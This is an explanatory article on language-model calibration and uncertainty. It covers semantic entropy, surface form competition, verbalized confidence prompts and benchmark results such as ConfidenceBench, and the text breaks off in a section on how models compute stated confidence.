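The usual explanation starts from what each kind of training rewards. Suppose that a certain question has answer A in 70% of cases and B in the rest, and nothing in the text shows which case it is. Next-token training penalizes the model by the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual answer. If it gives A a probability of $p$, the expected penalty is

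$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

The expected log loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where it is 0.61, and rises to 1.39 at $p = 0.99$. The model therefore does best when its probabilities match the frequencies.

Now let reinforcement learning pay 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

which rises all the way to $p = 1$. A model that always answers A earns the most, is right 70% of the time and has a token probability near 1. Developers often add a penalty for straying from the starting model, which stops $p$ short of 1 but still leaves it above 0.7. The same logic applies when the reward comes from human preference, and both Kadavath and colleagues and Tian and colleagues explain the damage along these lines.

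Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the first half of the argument to whole answers. If a base model were 70% confident on questions where it was right 60% of the time, it could reduce its training loss by shifting probability away from its most probable answers. Training should make such an easy improvement if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. They present this as a conjecture with partial proofs, and their experiments support it.

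Reinforcement learning is only part of the cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured how far models' outputs strayed from target frequencies, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. For the open model OLMo-2, the distance was 0.236 after next-token training, 0.321 after training on example replies, 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse replies, and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Training on pairs accounted for nearly half of the increase, and reinforcement learning added the least. An instruction-tuned Mistral model that had no RLHF also did worse than its base version. The experiment tested whether models can match frequencies on request, not whether they are right 70% of the time at 70% confidence, but it suggests that example replies alone can narrow a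 model's distribution.

If post-training mainly sharpens the probabilities, a user can flatten them again. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of an RLHF model on three different tests. With two options, that temperature turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.9 into 0.71. A user who has the log-probabilities for both options can make this adjustment afterward by dividing them by 2.5 and applying softmax. The right temperature depends on the model, as the spread in the table suggests, so the user needs a set of marked questions to find it. For P(True), the adjustment keeps every answer in the same order, so it can correct overconfidence but doesn't change AUROC.

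## Uncertainty about wording and uncertainty about meaning

Flattening a model's probabilities can correct overconfidence, but sequence probabilities and predictive entropy still don't separate lexical uncertainty, the spread of probability over different wordings, from semantic uncertainty, the spread over different meanings. Both measures treat a split between "Charles Darwin" and "Darwin" the same as a split between "Darwin" and "Wallace".

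### When two answers mean the same

Measuring semantic uncertainty requires a rule for when two answers have the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues call this relation semantic equivalence and give it three properties. It is reflexive (every answer means the same as itself), symmetric (if A means the same as B, B means the same as A) and transitive (if A means the same as B and B means the same as C, A means the same as C). These properties ensure that the relation divides all possible answers into non-overlapping groups, one for each meaning.

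Under their test, two answers are equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The answers are compared as replies to a particular question. On its own, "Paris" is a name and entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it makes the same claim as "The capital of France is Paris". Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the question. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are equivalent replies to "Who wrote *Tom Sawyer*?" but not to "What was Mark Twain's real name?"

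The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{a \in c} p(a \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with two invented sets of answers to the question about France. The table gives the entropies in nats.

| Answers and their probabilities | Entropy over wordings | Entropy over meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 0.5, "Rome" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
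| "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4, "London" 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The entropy over wordings is the same in both rows, although the model in the top row spreads its probability across different cities and the model in the bottom row puts most of it on one. Adding the probabilities of the two wordings for Paris gives that meaning a probability of 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325.

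### Splitting the entropy

The difference between 0.94 and 0.33 is itself an entropy. Each wording $a$ belongs to exactly one meaning $c$, so its probability is the probability of the meaning times the probability of choosing that wording for it:

$$p(a \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(a \mid c, x)$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all answers gives

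$$H(\text{wording}) = H(\text{meaning}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{meaning})$$

The last term is the average entropy of the wordings within each meaning, weighted by the probability of the meaning. The two wordings of "Paris" have shares of 5/9 and 4/9, so their entropy is 0.687. "London" has only one wording, so its entropy is zero. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.687 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.618. Adding the entropy over meanings, 0.325, gives the total of 0.943. About two-thirds of the model's apparent uncertainty is therefore only about how to phrase the answer.

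Since entropy is never negative, the entropy over meanings cannot exceed the entropy over wordings. *A Synonymous Variational Perspective on the Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2026) uses the same inequality in data compression theory, for cases where the receiver needs only a synonym of the original.

The wording term depends on how many ways an answer can be phrased, so it varies between questions and can change how their scores rank. Suppose a model is certain of the answer to one question but has 20 equally likely ways to phrase it, while on another question it assigns equal probability to two names, each with a single wording. The entropy over wordings is 3.00 nats for the first question and 0.69 for the second, so a user who checks the answer with the higher entropy will check the certain one instead of the uncertain one.

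Other scores have the same weakness. Kuhn and colleagues tested the margin, the probability of the most likely answer minus that of the runner-up. In the Paris example, the margin is 0.1 between wordings and 0.8 between meanings. When a 13-billion-parameter OPT model answered questions about a passage, the margin between wordings had an AUROC of only 0.54. They suggest this was partly because the margin between two paraphrases was often similar to the margin between two conflicting answers.

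### Competition between surface forms

The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings, so the probability of any one wording is only a lower limit on the probability of the meaning. "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, but the model's probability for the claim that Paris is the capital is 0.9.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studied this effect in multiple-choice tests that score the text of each option instead of its letter. In one question, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options for what he should use are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense, but "Bathtub", which is not an option, takes much of the probability that might have gone to it. In another example, GPT-3 correctly prefers "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but prefers "Canada"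 to "U.S. of A."

They also measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to two explanations for why a bar closed. "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the first was about 55 times as probable as the second, although the explanations are equally good. When they reversed the order and measured the log-probability of the bar closing after each explanation, it was about −12 in both cases, because the scored string was now the same.

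Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic prompt, such as "because", so that an option isn't ranked lower merely because its wording is rare. With it, the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions and from 61% to 67% on the set that contains the bath example.

Those gains do not prove that synonyms caused the original errors. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) limit how many errors synonyms could explain, since synonyms can't take more probability than the listed options leave over. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", their combined 0.45 would still be less than 0.55, and the choice would not change. For instruction-tuned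 models that saw the options and two solved examples in the prompt, competition from synonyms could have changed at most 5% of predictions on any of three datasets.

Listing the options therefore works well for multiple-choice questions, but an open-ended question has no options to list. Competition between wordings makes an open-ended answer's probability look too low, even though any wording of the right claim is correct. The user usually can't add up the probabilities of all the wordings. Lin and colleagues point out that this is sometimes feasible, but that the paraphrases of a complex claim are too numerous and have no clear boundary. Sampling needs no list, because each sampled answer expresses meaning $c$ with probability $p(c \mid x)$, whatever words it uses.

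Changes to the prompt can also move probability between synonyms. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a hypothetical clinical case in which "urgent review" has a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Rewording the prompt without adding information changes these to 0.20 and 0.40. The most likely phrase has changed, but the probability that the model calls the case urgent is 0.60 both times.

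### Hard cases

Answers such as "Paris" and "London" are easy to sort by meaning. Others are harder, sometimes because an equivalence relation doesn't suit them and sometimes because the person using it hasn't fully specified what counts as equivalent.

Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which Llama 2 Chat, an open model from 2023, was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so their method put the answers into different groups and flagged a likely confabulation, which is their term for a wrong answer that changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They comment that the difference between the day and the year was probably irrelevant here. The fault is in how the method was applied, because whether two answers are equivalent depends on the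 question, and "when" does not settle how precise the answer must be. Someone who needs only the year can ask for the year, and then the two answers are equivalent.

A vague answer causes a more serious problem when the specific answers conflict. Suppose a model is asked where Marie Curie was born and gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5, "Poland" 0.3 and "Kraków" 0.2. "Poland" is compatible with both cities. Counting it as a separate meaning gives an entropy of 1.03 nats, but wrongly treats it as an alternative to "Warsaw". Grouping it with "Warsaw" gives 0.50 nats, but assumes that "Poland" meant Warsaw. The problem lies in the definition itself, which requires separate groups even when the meanings of the answers overlap.

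Loosening the test does not fix it. For short facts in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. By that rule "Poland" matches both "Warsaw" and "Kraków", but the two cities contradict each other, so the relation is no longer transitive. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) instead uses an asymmetric rule, which accepts one answer in place of another if the first keeps all the relevant information and adds nothing misleading or superfluous. This suits grading, where a reference answer is fixed in advance. Sampled answers include no such reference, and a one-way relation does not sort them into groups whose entropy one could compute.

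When a question is ambiguous, the groups can be correct and still mislead. A model asked for the capital of Georgia may answer "Tbilisi" half the time and "Atlanta" the other half. These answers differ in meaning, so the entropy of 0.69 nats is real, but the model may have no uncertainty about the capital under either reading. The mistake is applying the relation to a sentence that can be read as two questions, and the remedy is to specify which Georgia. Ambiguous answers are a problem for the definition, because the sum over wordings and the entropy split both assume that each wording has one meaning. For example, "Cambridge", as the place where someone studied, may refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts.

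Some questions have many right answers. Lin and colleagues, for example, ask for a prime below 208. A model that chose evenly among all 46 would have a semantic entropy of ln 46, or 3.83 nats, without ever being wrong. This value follows correctly from the definition, since 2 and 3 are different answers, but treating the spread as a warning makes sense only if the question has a single right answer. Counting all primes as the same answer would remove the spread, but the user would then have to know which answers are right before measuring the uncertainty.

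Finally, when answers are nearly the same, their grouping can depend on the order in which they are compared. Suppose three equally frequent answers put the height of Everest at 8,840, 8,849 and 8,858 meters, and the user accepts differences of up to 10 meters. Each neighboring pair matches, but the outer two are 18 meters apart. A procedure that compares each new answer with the first member of a group will find one group if it starts from 8,849 and two if it starts from 8,840, so the entropy will be either 0 or 0.64 nats. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) removes the dependence on order by joining all answers connected by a chain of matches, but a long enough chain can join answers that are far apart.

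The definition fails in this example because "close enough" is not transitive, so it does not divide answers into distinct meanings. The program that compares answers can also make mistakes that look like failures of transitivity, but these are errors in applying the definition. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes can make their groups depend on the order of comparison, though they noticed no serious problem when they inspected the results.

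### Whether only meaning matters

Kuhn and colleagues write that "we almost always care about the semantic content of a sentence". As an argument for measuring semantic uncertainty alone, this needs three premises:

1. People act on what an answer tells them, so answers with the same meaning lead to the same action.
2. A confidence score should reflect only differences that could affect the action.
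3. The question and the answers are enough to determine which answers mean the same.

If all three hold, differences in wording are noise, and a score should leave them out. All three are plausible for a factual question with a short answer. A doctor who asks for the maximum dose of a drug will do the same thing whether the reply is "4 grams" or "The maximum is 4 g".

The main objection is that whether two answers count as the same depends on what they are for. Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, give the example of style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style. If a user asks for a formal version of an email and half the drafts are chatty, all the drafts may still have the same meaning. The semantic uncertainty may then be zero, even though half the drafts are not what the user asked for.

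They also describe a case in which equivalence separates answers that belong together. Suppose a model is certain that a whale is not a fish, but its explanation sometimes mentions lungs, sometimes milk and sometimes warm blood. Few of the full replies entail one another, so the semantic uncertainty is as high as if the model had no idea of the answer. One could correctly reply that the explanations should not count, because the question was only whether a whale is a fish. But that reply concedes the objection by using the purpose of the question to decide which parts of the answer matter.

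Wang and Holmes propose starting from the purpose. Let $S(a, a')$ measure how useful answer $a$ would be if $a'$ were the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's uncertainty is then the loss that it expects, by its own probabilities, from the best answer available:

$$U(x) = 1 - \max_{a} \sum_{a'} p(a' \mid x)\, S(a, a')$$

If $S$ is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, the uncertainty in the Paris example is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the user needs the exact string, perhaps to fill in a database field, $S$ is 1 only for identical strings and the uncertainty is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Semantic equivalence is one of many possible choices of $S$. *Foundations of Stochastic Lexical Calculus* (2026) similarly describes a grouping of models' input texts by equivalent information as "task relative, not a universal partition of language".

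The objection narrows the argument but does not defeat it, because differences that do not matter to the user are still noise even if "the same meaning" is replaced by "the same for this purpose". For factual questions, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) proposes that two answers are the same if they give the same fact in reply to the question. The paper reports that standard entailment models often fail to recognize such answers as the same. The models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital.

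Hoche and colleagues trained their own comparison model and tested it with and without the question as input. Across 18 combinations of small open models and datasets, leaving out the question lowered the average AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742. The drop was small but occurred in all 18 combinations. The datasets contained trivia and image questions, whose answers often make the relevant fact obvious, so the result may understate how much the question matters elsewhere.

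A purpose-relative measure requires someone to state the purpose. Dixon has the evaluator declare the possible states, such as "urgent" and "routine", before any testing. Otherwise, a researcher could keep redrawing the groups afterward until the score looked good.

### Certain of a false meaning

Even when answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, semantic entropy depends only on how the model spreads its probability across the meanings, not on which one is true. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.5, "It's Sydney" 0.4 and "Canberra" 0.1. The semantic entropy is 0.33 nats, the same as in the Paris example, but this model is wrong nine times out of ten.

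High semantic uncertainty is more informative than low semantic uncertainty. If a question has one right meaning, a sampled answer is right with the probability that the model gives to that meaning, which is at most the probability of its most probable meaning. A model that divides its answers evenly between two meanings is therefore wrong at least half the time. Low uncertainty gives no similar guarantee of accuracy. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to one meaning may be right 90% of the time, 10% of the time or never. This problem is especially serious for widespread misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, which tests for them, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of just 0.58 for semantic entropy.

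The probability of a meaning is also distinct from the probability that the claim is true. In Dixon's clinical example, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to phrases that call the case urgent. Comparing such probabilities with known outcomes in other cases might show that the chance the case is actually urgent is 0.51.

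## Asking a model how sure it is

A user can also ask the model directly for the probability that its answer is correct, which requires only text output. Lin and colleagues point out that this works even with systems that consult outside sources before answering and may have no usable token probability for the result.

The other reason to ask a model for its confidence is that the answer applies to a claim rather than to one wording of it, so the number need not be lower just because the claim can be worded in several ways. Lin and colleagues observe that someone who says a vaccine will probably work is expressing confidence in the vaccine, and could express the same confidence in other words.

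The number is still generated text, though, so it can vary between runs and need not match the model's accuracy or any internal state.

### Training GPT-3 to state its confidence

Gwern Branwen had GPT-3 state its uncertainty on simple trivia questions in 2020. In 2022, Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could learn to do this accurately, including on new kinds of question. They wrote 21 types of arithmetic question and divided them by number of digits and number format, so that some subtypes were much harder for GPT-3 than others.

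They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a set of examples. For each subtype of addition and subtraction, they sampled 100 questions, recorded GPT-3's answers and calculated the share that were right. This share became the target confidence for every answer of that subtype. If GPT-3 got 44 out of 100 right, for instance, they trained it to follow all 100 answers with "44%", including the wrong ones.

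These labels were crude. Lin and colleagues note that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low confidence target because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3. Training on these labels also rewarded the model more for recognizing hard types of question than for noticing a mistake in a particular answer.

One test set contained questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, and the other contained multiplication, division and related problems with one right answer each. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training types but 65% on the questions with several right answers, so a model that repeated its usual training confidences would have been far too cautious there. The answers stayed fixed, and only the source of the confidence changed. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the Brier score multiplied by 100.

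| Source of confidence | Several right answers | One right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| Constant that fit the training set best | 34.1 | 15.3 |

When a question had several right answers, they shared the probability, so the log-probability of GPT-3's answer made the model look much less reliable than it was. Its stated numerical confidence avoided this problem. On questions with only one right answer, the log-probability did better, and the stated confidence did no better than assigning the same confidence to every answer. The experiment therefore supports asking a model for its confidence when a question has many correct answers, but it doesn't show that asking is more accurate in general.

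Even the first result depended on the training questions. When Lin and colleagues trained the model on multiplication and division instead, the error of its stated confidence on questions with several right answers was 36.3, barely below the 37.4 for log-probability.

They also trained a version that gave one of five labels, each covering a fifth of the scale from 0 to 100%. Its error was 29.0 on one test set, worse than the version that gave numbers, and 12.7 on the other, where it did better. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked slightly better as labels than "low" and "high", so GPT-3 had evidently learned which label went with which level of accuracy without help from the ordinary meaning of the words.

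Fine-tuning proved largely unnecessary. With 50 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as after fine-tuning, although the prompted version needed token probabilities because it averaged over the model's five most probable confidence tokens. Later chat models follow instructions well enough that researchers usually just ask them how sure they are.

### Forms of the question

The sample prompts below are simplified versions of those that researchers use.

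| Form | Sample prompt |
|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | "Answer the question and give the probability, from 0 to 100, that you are right." |
| Two turns | "Answer the question." Then, in the same conversation: "How likely is that answer to be correct?" |
| After reasoning | "Work through the problem step by step, then give your answer and your confidence in it." |
| Fresh session | In a new conversation: "Here are a question and a possible answer. How likely is the answer to be correct?" |
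| Several guesses | "Give your four best guesses, with a probability for each one." |
| Full distribution | "List the possible answers and 'None of the above', with probabilities that add up to 1." |
| Phrases | "Answer the question and say whether your answer is almost certain, likely, unlikely or almost certainly wrong." |

Asking for the answer and confidence together takes one short request, and the other forms are attempts to improve on this method. Researchers often explain the scale too, so that "confidence" is not just a vague rating. Xiong and colleagues noted in every prompt that confidence meant how likely the answer was to be true.

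With a two-turn prompt, the model answers before it is asked for its confidence, so the request can't affect the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses a separate request of this kind, which defines 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderate confidence and 100 as certainty. Tian and colleagues found that calibration sometimes differed sharply between one-turn and two-turn prompts.

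Reasoning first should help the model understand the problem better before it judges its answer. In one variant, the model also gives a confidence for each step, and the user multiplies them. Five steps at 95% each give an overall confidence of 77%, so a long solution scores lower even if confidence in each step is high. Models that always reason before they answer, such as Claude Fable 5.2, state their confidence after reasoning even when the prompt does not ask for reasoning.

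Asking for confidence in a fresh session is meant to reduce a model's bias toward an answer it has already given. Xiong and colleagues based this method on the observation that people spot mistakes more easily in others' answers than in their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later measured an ownership bias, which is a more direct reason to try the method.

Another cause of overconfidence is that the model considers only one answer. A prompt can address this by asking for several guesses, each with a probability, and the user keeps the most probable one. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology experiments, which had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. But the probabilities can be inconsistent, since a model may give 70% to one answer and 40% to a conflicting one. Asking for a full distribution rules this out by requiring the probabilities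 to total 1, with "None of the above" covering any answers the model has not listed.

Phrases such as "likely" resemble the way people express doubt and spare the model from producing numbers, which language models have long handled poorly. The user then has to convert each phrase into a probability. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced the phrases evenly between 0 and 1. Tian and colleagues tried two other conversions, one based on a survey in which 123 people assigned a probability to each phrase, and the other based on the model's accuracy on graded questions. If answers that a model calls "likely" are right 60% of the time on those questions, "likely" counts as 0.6, whatever people normally mean by it.

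A user can also ask a model how sure it is before it attempts an answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 that tells the model to consider how many steps the problem needs and what could go wrong, without solving it, and then to give its confidence as a percentage. This could help a service decide which questions to send to a more expensive model.

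### Why so many answers are "90%"

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, on eight sets of questions about arithmetic, common sense, law and other subjects. When they asked a model for its answer and its confidence together, most stated values fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. They suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence, since human writing shows a similar pattern.

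Accuracy was much lower than these values. Average calibration error ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4. Average AUROC was 0.51 for GPT-3 and only 0.63 for GPT-4, so even GPT-4's confidence only weakly distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

Better prompts reduced calibration error more than they improved AUROC. On one set of arithmetic word problems, GPT-4 reasoned step by step, got 93.6% right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its calibration error was just 0.064, but its stated confidence was no help in telling wrong answers from right ones. Calibration error fell because accuracy rose towards a stated confidence that was always high.

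No way of asking worked best in every case. Asking for confidence in a fresh session gave the most consistent gains on GPT-4, while asking for several guesses did best on GPT-3.5. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) likewise summarizes the literature as finding that models are systematically overconfident, that the prompt has a large effect, and that no method is best everywhere.

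Newer models also tend to give round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found strong clustering on round numbers in GPT-5.2 and the open model Llama 4 Maverick when the scale ran from 0 to 100. Coarser or shifted scales, such as 0 to 5 or 60 to 100, changed the pattern. A stated value therefore depends partly on the scale, and a user who changes the scale has to check calibration again. The user also has to convert values correctly, since 80 is the halfway point on a scale where 60 means no confidence and 100 means certainty.

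### Recent models on ConfidenceBench

The broadest recent test is ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 private multiple-choice questions that ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questions fall equally into four types:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole and turns the mug over
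- calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option
- exact words from well-known books
- "unknowable" facts, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026

Each model answered every question three times at temperature 1 and gave its answer and confidence together. The prompt defined 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

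The main measure is the Brier score. The study's baseline is 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²). This is not a fair comparison for a model that gets most questions right. A more demanding comparison is the score from always stating a confidence equal to the model's own accuracy $p$, which is $p(1-p)$. The last column of the table gives this value, calculated from the published accuracies.

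| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | Brier for a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.760 | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.827 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 0.705 | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.758 | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.721 | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
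| GPT-5 nano | 0.705 | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.749 | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.745 | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.708 | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.673 | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.694 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.606 | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
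| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.578 | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.553 | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Five models score worse than the random guesser. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, still beat a constant confidence, so their stated confidence carried some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro is about level with its constant, and Claude Sonnet 4 is slightly worse than its own. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is much worse, because it gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80%, and the high-confidence answers were often wrong. It is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

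Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie for the top score, but Claude's is 43% below its constant and Gemini's only 28% below, so more of Gemini's result comes from answering correctly. The volunteer's score is about half that of a constant. By this comparison, the volunteer's confidence was the most informative of the three, although one person is weak evidence about people in general.

GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but the difference between standard and high effort is within the variation between runs.

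The mix of questions probably inflates the models' scores. A model can score well by stating 25% on unknowable questions and nearly 100% on calculations, even if its confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within either type. It would lose that advantage on questions of a single type. In the study of guessing authors' ages, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tied for first here, was one of the models that stated higher confidence when wrong than when right.

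Refusals also complicate the comparison because the study counts each one as a random answer with 25% confidence. GPT-5 nano refused 19% of the time. Across the models, the reason for most refusals was copyright, on questions that asked for a word from a book, not uncertainty. The benchmark also predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so its results don't cover the newest models.

### Spreading confidence over several answers

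ConfidenceBench used only the simplest form of the question. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, compared it with asking for two guesses and asking for a full distribution. The model reasoned first in each case. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions, two of them medical, and two sets of open-ended questions, one of which required diagnoses.

| Model and questions | Measure | One confidence | Two guesses | Distribution |
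|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, multiple choice | Brier | 0.263 | 0.197 | 0.163 |
| | AUROC | 0.648 | 0.734 | 0.760 |
| GPT-4.1, open-ended | Brier | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.210 |
| | AUROC | 0.679 | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| GPT-5 mini, all five sets | Brier | 0.192 | 0.179 | 0.160 |
| | AUROC | 0.760 | 0.768 | 0.778 |

The distribution did best in every row. GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed. AUROC rose only slightly for GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before it answers.

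The benefit was greatest on hard questions. On the harder medical set, where GPT-4.1 got about 40% right, asking for a distribution cut its calibration error from 0.564 to 0.290, which is still large. On the easier set, where it got 94% right, the error rose from 0.053 to 0.073. Listing alternatives may lead a model to take probability away from an answer that should have nearly all of it.

Wang and colleagues also removed the instruction to make the probabilities add up to 1. GPT-4.1's Brier score on multiple-choice questions worsened from 0.163 to 0.236. Dividing the stated probabilities by their total afterward brought it to 0.159, so a short program could replace the instruction for these questions. On open-ended questions, the same division gave an AUROC of 0.674, compared with 0.718 when the model followed the instruction. The instruction seems to make the model weigh the alternatives,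 which division afterward can't do.

Asking for a distribution gave worse results on olympiad mathematics, where it lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 73% to 67% and its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. Wang and colleagues explain that a step-by-step solution normally ends in one result, so the model has no natural set of rival answers to compare. Training with a reward for calibration largely reversed the decline, but users of closed models usually can't do this and have to choose a different prompt. A distribution also takes more tokens than a single number.

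### How people read a displayed confidence

Even a well-calibrated number is useful only if people understand it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The experiment randomized whether the answer was right or wrong and what appeared with it. Some participants saw no indicator and some saw only sources. The others saw high or low confidence, shown as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

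Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at an average of 3.77 on a five-point scale, and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62. Low confidence therefore made answers seem only a little less accurate. Participants trusted labels slightly more than percentages, although most of the eight people Warren and colleagues had interviewed beforehand preferred percentages because they seemed more exact.

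The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, correctness had a very large effect on trust, but the type of indicator had no detectable effect. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41. Part of this gap may be because they lost the extra trust that high confidence had created. Because the confidence level was random, the experiment measures how people react to an indicator, but not whether a calibrated one would help them catch mistakes over many answers.

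The interviews suggest that the effect was weak partly because people disagreed about what the number meant. Some took it as the probability that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who thinks "85%" means the system has checked the answer has little reason to check it again, even though an 85% probability of being correct means that about one such answer in seven should be wrong.

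## What a stated confidence reflects

The people whom Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what a displayed "85%" meant. Researchers disagree about something more basic, namely what inside a model produces the number. Four explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The model imitates how people talk about confidence | The numbers are round and high, and have little to do with whether a particular answer is right |
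| The model reads off its token probabilities | The number rises and falls with the answer's log-probability |
| The model makes a separate estimate of correctness | The number carries information that the log-probability lacks, and can be low for a wrong answer that the model gave a high probability |
| The model estimates how consistent its answers would be | The number is high whenever repeated answers would agree, even if they are wrong |

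More than one explanation may be partly true. For example, an internal estimate could determine which answers get higher numbers, while habits learned from human text raise all the numbers. Models favor multiples of five and values above 80, which is good evidence of such habits but doesn't explain why one answer gets 85% and another 95%.

### When the model forms the number

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and a token's activations can draw only on that token and those before it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used this fact to test when Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, computes its confidence. The prompt contained a trivia question and the model's answer, followed by a line break and more than a hundred tokens of text that asked for a confidence phrase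 and ended in a colon. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the request. If it computes its confidence only on request, the activations there should not yet contain information about that confidence.

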